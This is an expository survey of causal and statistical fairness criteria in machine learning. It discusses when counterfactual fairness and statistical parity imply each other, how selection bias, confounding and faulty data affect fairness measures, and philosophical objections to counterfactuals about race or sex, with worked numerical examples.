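The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity does not hold if A and the background variables share a cause. In the earlier example of confounding by region, the employer selects 30% of one group and 50% of the other, but it is counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's group would not change their score.

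Protecting region as well would avoid this. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, assume that counterfactual fairness requires every cause of a protected attribute to be protected too. Silva replies that protecting these causes is a value judgement and was never required, and accepts some blame for a confusing paragraph in the original counterfactual fairness paper.

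Even if nothing in the model causes A, parity can fail because of how people got into the data. Suppose that in the first employer's model only people who score 50 or more apply. Group 1's applicants then have a U between 50 and 100. Members of group 2 get 20 extra points, so their applicants have a U between 30 and 100. If an employer selects every applicant with a U of 70 or more, its decision about each person would be the same in either group. But it selects 60% of group 1's applicants (30 out of every 50) and 43% of group 2's (30 out of every 70).

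The *ignorability* assumption fails here. It holds when the members of one group, if they had belonged to the other, would look like its actual members. A randomised trial ensures this by assigning people to groups by chance. For the law-school data, it would mean that if the male applicants had been born female, they would have had the same spread of grades and test scores as the actual female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the 1950s most male students would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

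They assume that ignorability holds in the whole population, as it roughly does for sex at birth. They then prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies statistical parity in a data set if and only if ignorability also holds among the people in it.

An analyst who has only the applicants' records can easily miss the problem. Standard causal models assume that U has the same distribution in both groups. In the example, a group 1 applicant who scored 70 did better than 40% of that group's applicants. A standard model that preserves rank would match this applicant with a group 2 applicant who scored 78, which is better than 40% of group 2's applicants, but the true counterfactual score is 90. A predictor based on this model would meet parity among the applicants, but it would add only 8 of the 20 points that the applicant lost. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings,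 trying to achieve counterfactual fairness with a standard model achieves only parity.

Fawkes and colleagues illustrate this with a disability that halves the time people can study. Disabled people who still qualify for law school are exceptional, but a standard model treats them as average. Silva responds that a counterfactually fair predictor would rate a disabled applicant at least as highly as a non-disabled applicant with the same score, because the disabled applicant would have scored higher without the disability. Both points can be true, because Silva assumes the right counterfactuals, while Fawkes and colleagues worry about the ones a standard model would estimate.

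They also found a test that can expose the problem. Only 33% of the people in the Adult data are women, compared with 50.9% of the US population at the time, so a woman was 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. If ignorability held in the data, women with any given record would be 0.475 times as likely to be included as they would have been as men, so their chance of inclusion would be at most 47.5%. But the data include everyone in the census database who met a few simple conditions, such as working some hours and earning over $100. Women who met these conditions therefore had a 100% chance of inclusion, which means ignorability does not hold.

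No standard causal model can therefore give the right counterfactuals for sex on Adult, one of the field's most common data sets. Passing the test wouldn't show that a model is right. For the law-school data, Fawkes and colleagues argue more simply that law students aren't a random sample and that grades and test scores affect who applies.

### Different criteria for different kinds of bias

When selection affects the data, a counterfactually fair predictor can fail statistical parity and meet another group criterion instead. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show which criterion corresponds to which kind of bias. Under their definition, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the record that A doesn't affect, so the group criterion it meets depends on how that part relates to A in the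 data.

- *Measurement error leads to parity.* Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The part of the record that race doesn't affect has the same distribution in each group, and so do predictions from it.
- *Selection on the outcome leads to equalised odds*, which requires equal selection rates among people with the same recorded outcome. An example is a data set of lab tests that is more likely to include people who are ill or well off.
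- *Selection on the predictors leads to calibration*, which requires that a favourable prediction is right equally often in each group. This can happen if people's finances and group both affect whether they become a bank's customers. If only the better-off members of one group joined, a predictor that uses finances will approve more of that group, but approved customers will repay at the same rate in both.

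Selection on the outcome can make a counterfactually fair predictor fail statistical parity. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease. A hospital tests everyone in the rich group, but in the poor group it tests only the 200 who are ill and half of the other 800. The test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their wealth. A predictor that uses only the test result is counterfactually fair. In the hospital's data, it flags 26% of rich patients (260 of 1,000) and 37% of poor ones (220 of 600), because a third of the poor patients tested are ill, compared with a fifth of the rich ones. Parity therefore fails, but equalised odds holds because the predictor flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups.

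Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult data with an invented protected attribute. They added each kind of bias artificially and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on the result. In each case, only the gap for the matching criterion was close to zero:

| Kind of bias | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
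| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% versus 82.8%) but more accurate on data without the added bias (82.0% versus 80.3%).

Anthis and Veitch describe these results as equivalences, but the experiment tests only whether counterfactual fairness implies the group criterion, and most of the proof covers the same direction. The proof that the group criterion implies counterfactual fairness relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that effects never cancel out exactly. This assumption is often reasonable for effects that arise naturally, but much less so for a predictor that a developer has adjusted to meet parity, because the adjustment works by making effects cancel. The employer in Silva's example compares each score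 with the average for the applicant's own group. This cancels the effect of group on the average score, so parity holds even when a change of group would reverse half the decisions.

Anthis and Veitch also assume that A has no causes in the model and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that, within each group, only the part of the record that A doesn't affect can help predict the outcome. This excludes common cases, such as when a borrower can't repay a loan because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them.

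### Parity at each level of ability

The regression method of Generali Lince and colleagues enforces parity at each level of an unrecorded ability, V. They proved that in their causal model this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Parity at each level also implies overall parity, because V is independent of the protected attribute. The converse is false, because differences between groups at different levels of V can cancel out overall.

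To show this, they constructed artificial data in which a recorded feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. A method that enforced only overall parity treated people with high values of the feature alike, although they were the ablest members of one group and the least able of the other. It achieved overall parity but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. Enforcing parity at each level of ability removed all the counterfactual unfairness but produced 18% more error than the first method.

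The equivalence also depends on redrawing luck at random in their counterfactual, so that a decision that changes only because of luck doesn't count against the predictor. If the scores of Silva's applicants had nothing to do with ability, all the changed decisions at ρ = 0 would count as luck under this approach, and the employer would pass.

### Which implications hold

In this table, "yes" means that the implication holds for every predictor that fits the assumptions.

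| Assumptions | Does counterfactual fairness imply parity? | Does parity imply counterfactual fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Some causal model, with no further restrictions | No | No |
| A shares an unprotected cause with the background variables | No | No |
| Selection into the data depends on A and the rest of the record | No | No |
| Background variables are independent of A in the data | Yes | No |
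| The same, and everyone would keep their rank in the other group, and predictions rise with the score in both groups | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement error, as in Anthis and Veitch | Yes | Only if no effects cancel out |
| Selection on the outcome, as in Anthis and Veitch | No, but it implies equalised odds | No |
| Selection on the predictors, as in Anthis and Veitch | No, but it implies calibration | No |
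| The record reveals ability, ability is independent of A, and the counterfactual draws new luck, as in Generali Lince and colleagues | Yes | No, but parity at each level of ability does |

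## Can counterfactual claims about race or sex be tested, and do they make sense?

Most results connecting counterfactual fairness with statistical parity assume that the causal model is right. Some critics argue that no data could show which model is right. Others argue that a question like "would the employer have hired her if she were white?" has no clear meaning, in which case even unlimited data wouldn't help.

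### Why the data leave the answer open

When a decision is yes or no, each applicant is one of four types. The employer would select them in either group, in neither group, only as a member of group 1, or only as a member of group 2. The first employer selects 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Suppose no hidden common cause is at work, so an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would find the same two rates. If k is the share of people whom the employer would select only in group 1, the shares of the four types are:

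| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Selected in either group | 0.3 − k |
| Selected only in group 1 | k |
| Selected only in group 2 | 0.2 + k |
| Selected in neither group | 0.5 − k |

Every k from 0 to 0.3 gives selection rates of 30% and 50%, but the share of people whose result depends on their group is 0.2 + 2k, which ranges from 20% to 80%. The two sets of equations for this employer give the extremes, with k = 0 if group 2 gets 20 extra points and k = 0.3 if group 2's score is 120 − U. More data would make the estimates of the two selection rates more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for k, because we never observe the same person's result in both groups. For the same reason, the correlation between two potential scores is unknowable.

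Other facts about the applicants can narrow the range. Suppose half of each group is over 40, and the employer selects 60% of the older applicants in group 1 and 90% of those in group 2. Among younger applicants, it selects nobody in group 1 and 10% in group 2. The overall rates are still 30% and 50%, but group now matters for between 30% and 50% of older applicants and for exactly 10% of younger ones, so the overall share is between 20% and 30%. This works because group membership doesn't affect age, but race and sex affect much of what employers record, such as education and work history.

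### Limits on the effect for one kind of person

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) works out when a counterfactual is *identifiable*, meaning that an analyst who knows the causal graph can calculate it from the data. The paper assumes a graph without hidden common causes and considers people with a given profile, such as a certain age and education. Their chance of a given prediction, had they been in the other group, is unidentifiable exactly when the profile includes something that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the prediction. Even when the data can't give a single answer, they may still rule out some answers.

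For the employer with two roles, the role applied for is such a variable. Of the 1,000 applicants in group 1, 800 applied for role X, where the employer selects 20%. To say how they would have fared if they had been in group 2, the analyst has to know which role each of them would then have chosen, but the records show only the role they did choose.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by trying every possible value of the unknown variable and reporting the lowest and highest results. The employer selects 20% of group 2's applicants for role X and 70% for role Y. The 800 applicants would therefore have had an average chance of between 20% and 70% if they had been members of group 2, so being in their own group lowered their average chance by between 0 and 50 percentage points.

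These limits are wider than they need to be. If group membership explains the whole difference in role choices, 600 of the 1,000 people in group 1 would have chosen role Y as members of group 2. At most 200 of these 600 actually chose role Y, so between 400 and 600 of them come from the 800 who applied for role X. As members of group 2, the 800 would then have had an average chance of between 45% and 57.5%, so being in group 1 lowered their average chance by between 25 and 37.5 percentage points. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a general method for calculating such limits for most causal criteria, including path-specific ones. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives one for any counterfactual fairness measure for categorical data, without assuming that effects are linear.

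Wu and colleagues tested their limits on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the true equations. The effect here is how much a disadvantaged person's chance of a favourable decision would rise in the other group:

| Profile | Lower limit | True effect | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

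An auditor who tolerates an effect of 0.05 could be sure, without knowing the equations, that the decisions were unfair to people with profiles 1, 2 and 4. The auditor couldn't tell whether they were unfair to people with profile 3, although the true effect was small enough to pass.

A developer can also adjust a classifier until both limits lie within the tolerance. On the Adult census data, the adjusted classifier was 69.5% accurate, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary logistic regression and 66.9% for a model that used only non-descendants of sex. Kusner and colleagues' residual method reached 73.9% but was clearly unfair for some profiles. The test put that method at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues had reduced every variable to two values, and residuals make more sense for continuous scores. The adjusted classifier is guaranteed to stay within the tolerance only if the causal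 graph is right, and for Adult an algorithm had inferred the graph from the data.

### Fairness under several models

People may disagree about the causal graph or about which effects count as unfair. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) give the example of a strict meritocrat who thinks that the hours a student has studied should stay the same in the counterfactual, even if race influenced them. They looked for predictors that would be fair under every one of several competing causal models.

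Requiring exact counterfactual fairness under several causal models is usually too strict. Suppose two experts see a 20-point gap between two groups' average test scores. One thinks group membership causes all of it. The other thinks it causes 10 points and the rest comes from the region where people's families live. If a predictor has the form b × score + c × A, where A is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, then changing a person's group changes their prediction by 20b + c under the first expert's model and by 10b + c under the second's. Both changes are zero only if b and c are zero, in which case everyone gets the same prediction. Russell and colleagues note that as the list of models grows, constant predictors are eventually the only ones that are fair under all of them.

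Russell and colleagues therefore allow the prediction to change by up to ε (epsilon). With c = −15b, the prediction changes by 5b in each expert's model, in opposite directions, so a tolerance of 2 points allows b to be as high as 0.4. If a model leaves a person's background variables uncertain, the change must stay within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ (delta). During training, the method penalises any change beyond ε under each model. They chose the smallest penalty that met the condition for 95% of people. They did not average the fair predictions from different models, because the average could be very unfair under one of them.

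They tested this on the law-school survey and on COMPAS, with two causal models for each. On both data sets, the method could trade accuracy for fairness, and on COMPAS it did much better than a constant prediction even at strict settings. A simple linear model matched a neural network on COMPAS only at loose settings, such as an ε of 0.13 and a δ of 0.5. With that δ, a prediction may change by more than 0.13 half the time, which is a weak form of fairness.

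A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a list of candidate models and doesn't explain where to get one. That seems right. The method is useful when a few experts have each proposed a model, but it doesn't help if all the models are wrong in the same way.

### Hidden common causes

Most causal models assume that there are no unrecorded common causes, and the data usually can't confirm this. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how unfair a supposedly fair predictor would be if the assumption were false. For the law-school survey, their procedure was:

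1. Fit a model in which race affects both earlier grades (GPA) and the entrance exam score (LSAT), and GPA affects LSAT. Train a fair predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit the model again, but let the error terms of GPA and LSAT have a correlation of p, as they would if family income had raised both.
3. Use this second model to calculate what each student's scores would have been with a different race.
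4. Give those scores to the fair predictor and measure the average squared change in its predictions.

Repeating this for different values of p shows how much confounding would make the predictor unacceptably unfair. Experts can then judge whether that much confounding is plausible, as they can with the breakdown level for risk assessments.

On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from 0, rose only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and numerical problems the final rise. They found a similar curve using a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. In that test, they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, and used an algorithm to search for the worst combination of three correlations.

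The slow rise is less reassuring than it looks, because the correlations are only between the scores, not between the scores and race. If the equations were linear, these correlations would make no difference, because the data would already show how much each score changes with race. A hidden cause of both scores would affect only how much of the change in LSAT comes through GPA. The unfairness in these tests must therefore come from nonlinearity in the fitted equations or from the fitting method. A hidden cause of both race and the scores, such as region in the two-expert example, would be more serious, but the experiments didn't include one.

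Kilbertus and colleagues also report that their fair predictors remained less unfair than two ordinary ones, even with strong confounding. But they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, by how far those predictions were from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor could do badly on that measure just because it used more information.

### Uncertain graphs and observers who disagree

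Data often can't show which way an arrow in a causal graph points. For example, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same pattern of associations. Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to check by hand. Valério and colleagues resample the data many times, collect the graphs that fit, and calculate the switch rates under each.

They tried this on 1,000 artificial cases with a protected attribute, A, and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows one classifier's positive switch rate, the share of negative predictions that a change in A would turn positive:

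| What the analyst assumes | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0 to 0.68 |
| Neither feature affects A | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| A does not affect X₂ | 0.19 | 0 to 0.64 |
| A does not affect X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.05 |

The last row has the narrowest interval, so an analyst who made that assumption would be confident that there was almost no discrimination. But that confidence would come from the assumption, which removes the main path by which A could have an effect, and a narrow interval doesn't show that the graph is right.

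The same thing happened with sex on the Adult data, although the assumption was easier to defend there. Without any restrictions, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with a lot of uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues assumed that factors like occupation or education could not affect a person's sex, age, race or country of birth, the audit indicated with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

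Álvarez measures how much the disagreement between competing models matters, rather than trying to combine the models. He simulated two credit officers who judged 300 applicants from the German credit data. Their causal graphs differed only in that the first officer's had a direct arrow from gender to credit risk.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
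| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Counterfactual effect of being female on approvals | −15 points | +4 points |

The officers reached different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants but were about equally accurate, so accuracy couldn't show which graph was better. The data were little help either. In a separate experiment, Álvarez replaced the estimated strength of the gender arrow, 0.383, with 0.003, which is two standard errors lower and roughly at the edge of the usual 95% confidence interval.

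The gap in approval rates was 59 points for the first officer and 17 for the second because they made different decisions. If both had looked at the same list of decisions, they would have counted the same gap, so statistical parity doesn't depend on the observer. They could still have disagreed about whether those decisions were counterfactually fair.

### Faults in the data behind parity measures

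Anyone who counts selections avoids these disputes about causes, but the count is only as good as the records. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three common faults in the data behind fairness measures:

- *Proxy labels.* The recorded outcome is a stand-in for the one that matters. A company may want to predict how good an employee will be but have only performance reviews, which may be biased.
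- *Selection.* Some people are missing. A bank knows who repaid only among those to whom it lent.
- *Other policies.* The institution influences the outcome in some other way. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group will default.

By their listing, of 12 standard data sets based on real decisions, 9 had proxy labels, 11 had selection bias, 11 had outcomes that other policies affected, and 8 had all three faults.

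They trained 18 classifiers on each of the benchmark data sets and calculated how large the gap between groups could be for a given amount of each fault. Statistical parity was the most robust measure. Measures that compare how often predictions are right were the most fragile. When a classifier was trained on Adult to meet equalised odds, the gap could be as large as mathematically possible if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing from the data. The real gap may be much smaller, but an auditor who knew only that the data had these faults couldn't rule out this worst case.

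Wrong labels affect statistical parity less because it doesn't use the outcome. They may lead a model to make worse decisions, but they don't change how many people it selects. Measures that use the outcome often divide by a small number. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, 50 wrong records are 5% of the total but could be half of the recorded defaults.

Wrong labels do not always distort these measures. Suppose the police miss some reoffending but never record an offence that didn't happen, and within each race, whether they miss it is unrelated to the tool's prediction. Fawkes and colleagues show that the false negative rate is then still correct, because the reoffenders who are caught are a representative sample of all reoffenders.

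Missing people do affect statistical parity. If the first employer's records lack 5% of each group, the true selection rate could be anywhere from 28.5% to 33.5% in group 1 and from 47.5% to 52.5% in group 2. The risk difference, 0.2 in the records, could then be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.24. An auditor also has to decide whether to count people who didn't apply. If women don't apply to a firm because they know it rarely hires them, its selection rates among applicants may look equal.

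Mistakes in recording the protected attribute also matter, although Fawkes and colleagues didn't study them. If the employer's records put a random 10% of each group in the other group, the selection rates become 32% and 48%, and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. Mistakes that aren't random can widen the gap. If the records instead list 100 selected applicants from group 1 as members of group 2, the rates become 22% and 55%, and the gap grows to 0.32. The records of the decisions could also contain errors.

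A complete and correct list of decisions and group memberships would give the exact statistical parity gap, but even a perfect record of every applicant's life wouldn't show what would have happened to them if they had belonged to the other group.

### Is there such a thing as the same person with another race?

The other objection would apply even if we had perfect data. Critics argue that no change in a person's race could leave everything else the same. The court's test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* requires such a change to the employee's race, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes as a change in a person's race "and only their race". An essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Pearl cites the case in support of his causal theory of discrimination.

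The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument at length in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. She rejects the idea that race is like a drug that an experimenter could give to one of two otherwise identical people. She thinks earlier critics' main objection, that nobody can manipulate a person's race, misses the point because people can change the signs of race. The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy disguises himself as a white man.

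Her objection is that this treats race as only its signs, such as skin colour. If race is instead a social position, it partly consists of how institutions treat people, where they can live, and what others expect of them. Similarly, owning property and renting it out is what makes someone a landlord, not an effect of being one, so it makes no sense to ask how a landlord would live if they had never owned any property. In the same way, if we change someone's race but keep every social fact about them the same, it isn't clear what we have changed.

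Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", which means that the word both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. Finding that race made a difference would therefore not be enough to show discrimination. She thinks one also needs an account of the social practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal graphs. These graphs assume *modularity*, which means that one causal route can be changed without changing the others. In the Berkeley case, for example, an analyst can delete the arrow from sex to department choice and still treat sex as the same variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Removing them one by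 one leaves a physical trait, and treating people differently because of a physical trait isn't what makes sex discrimination especially wrong. They suggest diagrams that show what a social category consists of, which could be used to ask how the category's meaning would change if some of its features changed.

Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this objection because it lets a person's schooling and test scores change with their race. But it still needs background variables, such as aptitude, that stay the same when race changes. If growing up as a member of a group shapes a person's aptitudes and ambitions, there may be little left to hold constant. Path-specific fairness has the same problem. A later essay in Phenomenal World points out that this approach still treats race as a variable at the start of a causal diagram that can be switched, with effects that follow the paths below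 it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) compare two ways of deciding whether a counterfactual is true. The first is to look at possible worlds that are similar enough to ours, and the second is to use a causal model. Both require a decision about which facts to keep fixed. For race and sex, this decision depends on what one thinks these categories are. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want researchers to state their view of the category, how they evaluate the counterfactual and the ethical reason for the comparison before they use such counterfactuals.

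The objection works well against the phrase "everything else the same", but its strongest versions may be overstated. Something can be part of a group's social position without being true of every member. Segregated housing may be part of what race is in the United States, yet some black Americans live in mostly white neighbourhoods. We can therefore ask what would have happened to a particular person in a different neighbourhood, and the answer may matter for fairness. The critics do show that "had A been different" is incomplete until someone says what the change includes.

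### Three replies

One reply, which Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016, is to treat race as a set of components, such as a person's name, dialect, neighbourhood or skin colour, and to study those. Each component could change without the others, and researchers can vary some of them in experiments. This makes the questions clear and sometimes testable, but it gives up the idea of a single effect of race. The effects of the components may not even add up to a total. Suppose an employer selects 30% of applicants whose name and neighbourhood both suggest group 1, and 50% of all other applicants. For the first set of applicants, changing either the name or the neighbourhood would raise the selection rate by 20 percentage points, but changing both would also raise it by 20, not 40. Someone also has to choose which components to include, which raises the question of what race is again.

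Another reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is that the counterfactual changes the decision-maker's perception of a person's race rather than the race itself. The change happens at a definite moment, such as when a recruiter opens an application, and everything before it stays the same. This makes the counterfactual fairly clear and fits experiments that swap the names on job applications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference, and note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of their race.

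This version, like the court's test, leaves out everything that happened before the decision. It also works poorly for software. If a model doesn't receive race as an input, there is no perception of race to change, so the insurer that charged more for red cars would pass. Even with a human recruiter, it isn't always clear what the experiment changes, since a name may suggest social class as well as race.

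Others deny that a cause has to be something anyone could manipulate, as the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi did for race in 2013. The Moon causes the tides, although nobody can move it. In a structural causal model, setting A to another value means replacing an equation, which doesn't require any real procedure. Of the three replies, only this one keeps counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues defined it, including the effects of race on a person's whole life. But it leaves no way to check the full counterfactual by experiment, so the difficulties with unknown equations and hidden causes remain.

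It also doesn't answer Kohler-Hausmann, who never relied on the claim that race can't be manipulated. We know what it would mean for the Moon to be somewhere else, even though we can't move it there. It is less clear what it would mean for someone to have had another race all their life and still be the same person. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* tries to deal with this by treating race as a high-level summary of more specific features and stating explicitly how the two levels relate. This would at least let critics see which social facts the analyst counts as part of race and which as its effects. Analysts can't determine from the data where to draw that line, so two who draw it differently may both be consistent and still disagree about whether the same decision was fair.

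## What does each criterion permit, and what does it cost?

Statistical parity and counterfactual fairness each allow some decision rules that few people would call fair. Each can also force an institution to make less accurate decisions.

### Equal rates through bad choices

Statistical parity limits how many people an employer selects from each group, but not which ones. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would do the job well, and the employer selects 400 from each. It picks 400 good candidates from group 2, but deliberately picks 400 from group 1 who would do badly. This satisfies parity, and a year later the employer can cite the poor results of its group 1 hires as a reason not to hire from that group. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A milder version apparently happens when auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority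 candidates, but the firm takes little care to invite the best ones.

The paper gives two more examples of unfair rules that meet parity:

- In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group it is the reverse. An organisation that recruits finance students at equal rates gets the best of one group and the weakest of the other.
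- An advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not.

Counterfactual fairness rules out all three practices if the causal model is right, because in each case a change of group would change whom the institution chooses. But like parity, it permits some useless rules, such as drawing names from a hat.

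A defender of parity can reply that it is a check on outcomes, not a full account of fairness. Failing the check is a reason to look more closely, even though passing it doesn't prove that the employer chose well. *Fairness Through Awareness* takes a similar view. It calls parity insufficient by itself and proposes that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment, but it then looks for ways to combine this with parity.

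That is hard when the groups differ. Suppose a lender has one ad with good terms and one with worse terms, and 900 of the 1,000 people in a minority have low credit scores, as do 900 of the 9,000 people in the majority. If people with low scores see the good offer with probability x and people with high scores with probability y, the minority sees it at a rate of 0.9x + 0.1y and the majority at 0.1x + 0.9y. These rates are equal only if x = y, so the lender has to ignore credit scores.

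Without parity, a lender that wanted to avoid the minority could replace the worse offer with a hostile message, which would reach 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. The paper therefore suggests keeping parity and requiring similar treatment for similar people only within each group. One argument for this is that credit scores may understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities, so the strongest members of the minority may be comparable to the strongest members of the majority.

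### Why parity conflicts with equalised odds

For an employer, equalised odds means selecting the same share of good candidates in both groups, and the same share of poor ones. Let p be the share of a group who are good candidates, t the share of good candidates whom the employer selects, and f the share of poor candidates whom it selects. The group's selection rate is then

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

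If t and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

s₂ − s₁ = (p₂ − p₁) × (t − f).

Parity requires the right-hand side to be zero. So either the groups have equal shares of good candidates, or t = f, meaning good and poor candidates are equally likely to get the job.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 500 of 1,000 in group 2 are good candidates. An employer that could identify them perfectly would select exactly those 700 people. This meets equalised odds, but the selection rates are 20% and 50%. To meet parity with the same 700 places, it has to select 350 from each group:

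| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates selected | 200 of 200 (100%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Poor candidates selected | 150 of 800 (19%) | 0 of 500 (0%) |

The employer now makes 300 mistakes. Choosing a different common selection rate wouldn't reduce that number, because a group's error rate is at least the gap between its selection rate and its share of good candidates. So under parity, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points.

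Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the same conflict for a bank that chooses which mortgage applications to examine further. In their invented data, 10% of 2,000 younger applicants and 33% of 6,000 more experienced workers repay on time. The table gives the share whom the bank picks under three rules, with younger applicants first:

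| Rule | All applicants | Those who would repay | Those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 34%, 43% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 26%, 10% |

Rule A meets both statistical parity and equalised odds but is no better than a lottery. Rule B meets only equalised odds, and rule C meets only parity.

Bargh and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar result and add a geometric proof. For a given selection rate, a group's possible pairs of t and f lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. If p differs between the groups, their lines cross only where t = f.

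They advise anyone who relies on parity to first find out whether the groups have different rates of good outcomes. This matters even if nobody has recorded the outcomes, because a parity check can't reveal unequal error rates. A bank that uses rule C would pass the check, although it picks unreliable younger applicants more than twice as often as unreliable older ones.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

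These drawbacks are real only if the records are right. Suppose that 500 people in each group would do the job well, but biased supervisors give good reviews to only 200 of the 500 in group 1, and to all 500 in group 2. A tool that predicts reviews perfectly selects 200 people from group 1 and 500 from group 2. It meets equalised odds according to the records, but it rejects 300 good candidates from group 1 and none from group 2. If the employer selected 500 people from each group instead, at least 300 of the selections from group 1 would count as mistakes according to the records, even if all 500 did the job well.

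This is why *Machine learning fairness notions* considers parity suitable when the recorded outcome can't be trusted. Bargh and colleagues similarly distinguish outcomes like loan repayment, which a bank can record objectively, from past hiring decisions, which may contain discrimination.

However, parity corrects only the number of people selected. An employer that knows it should select 500 people from group 1 still has to find the 300 whose reviews would be unfairly bad, and a tool trained on those reviews won't help much. Parity is also the wrong correction unless the groups really have equal shares of good candidates.

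The harder case is when the data accurately record an unjust situation, as when borrowers default because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them. Approving more of these borrowers costs the lender money and may leave some of them with debts they can't repay. Whether to accept those losses depends on who should bear the burden of the earlier discrimination, which can't be determined by measuring accuracy.

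### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Causal criteria can also lead to worse policies. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that for almost every population, policies that satisfy many of these criteria are *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is another policy with the same limit on places that every stakeholder prefers.

Their main example is a college that wants more graduates and a more diverse student body. The proof makes three main assumptions:

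- Stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.
- The benefit of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so there are no large blocks of tied applicants.
- "Almost every" has a technical meaning. Exceptions exist, but they depend on coincidences that a slight change in the population would destroy.

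If a college rejects one applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, every stakeholder would prefer to swap them. An undominated policy must therefore set a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one free choice. Counterfactual equalised odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate if admitted and one for those who wouldn't, and one free choice can satisfy both only by coincidence.

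The result also covers principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. It doesn't cover counterfactual predictive parity in general, but Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that policies meeting that criterion are also dominated in some common cases where the target group has a lower graduation rate.

They illustrated the result by simulating 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belonged to a target group with fewer educational opportunities. The college could admit half of all applicants and saw only their race and test score. The best policy under counterfactual fairness was to admit every applicant with a probability of one half. The same policy was best under a path-specific criterion that forbade only the effect of race on test scores through educational opportunities.

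The lottery admits about 16,700 people from the target group, and the simulation's equations imply that about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would admit the same number from the target group, and roughly 39,000 students would graduate. It could then give a few hundred more places to the target group and still have far more graduates than under the lottery.

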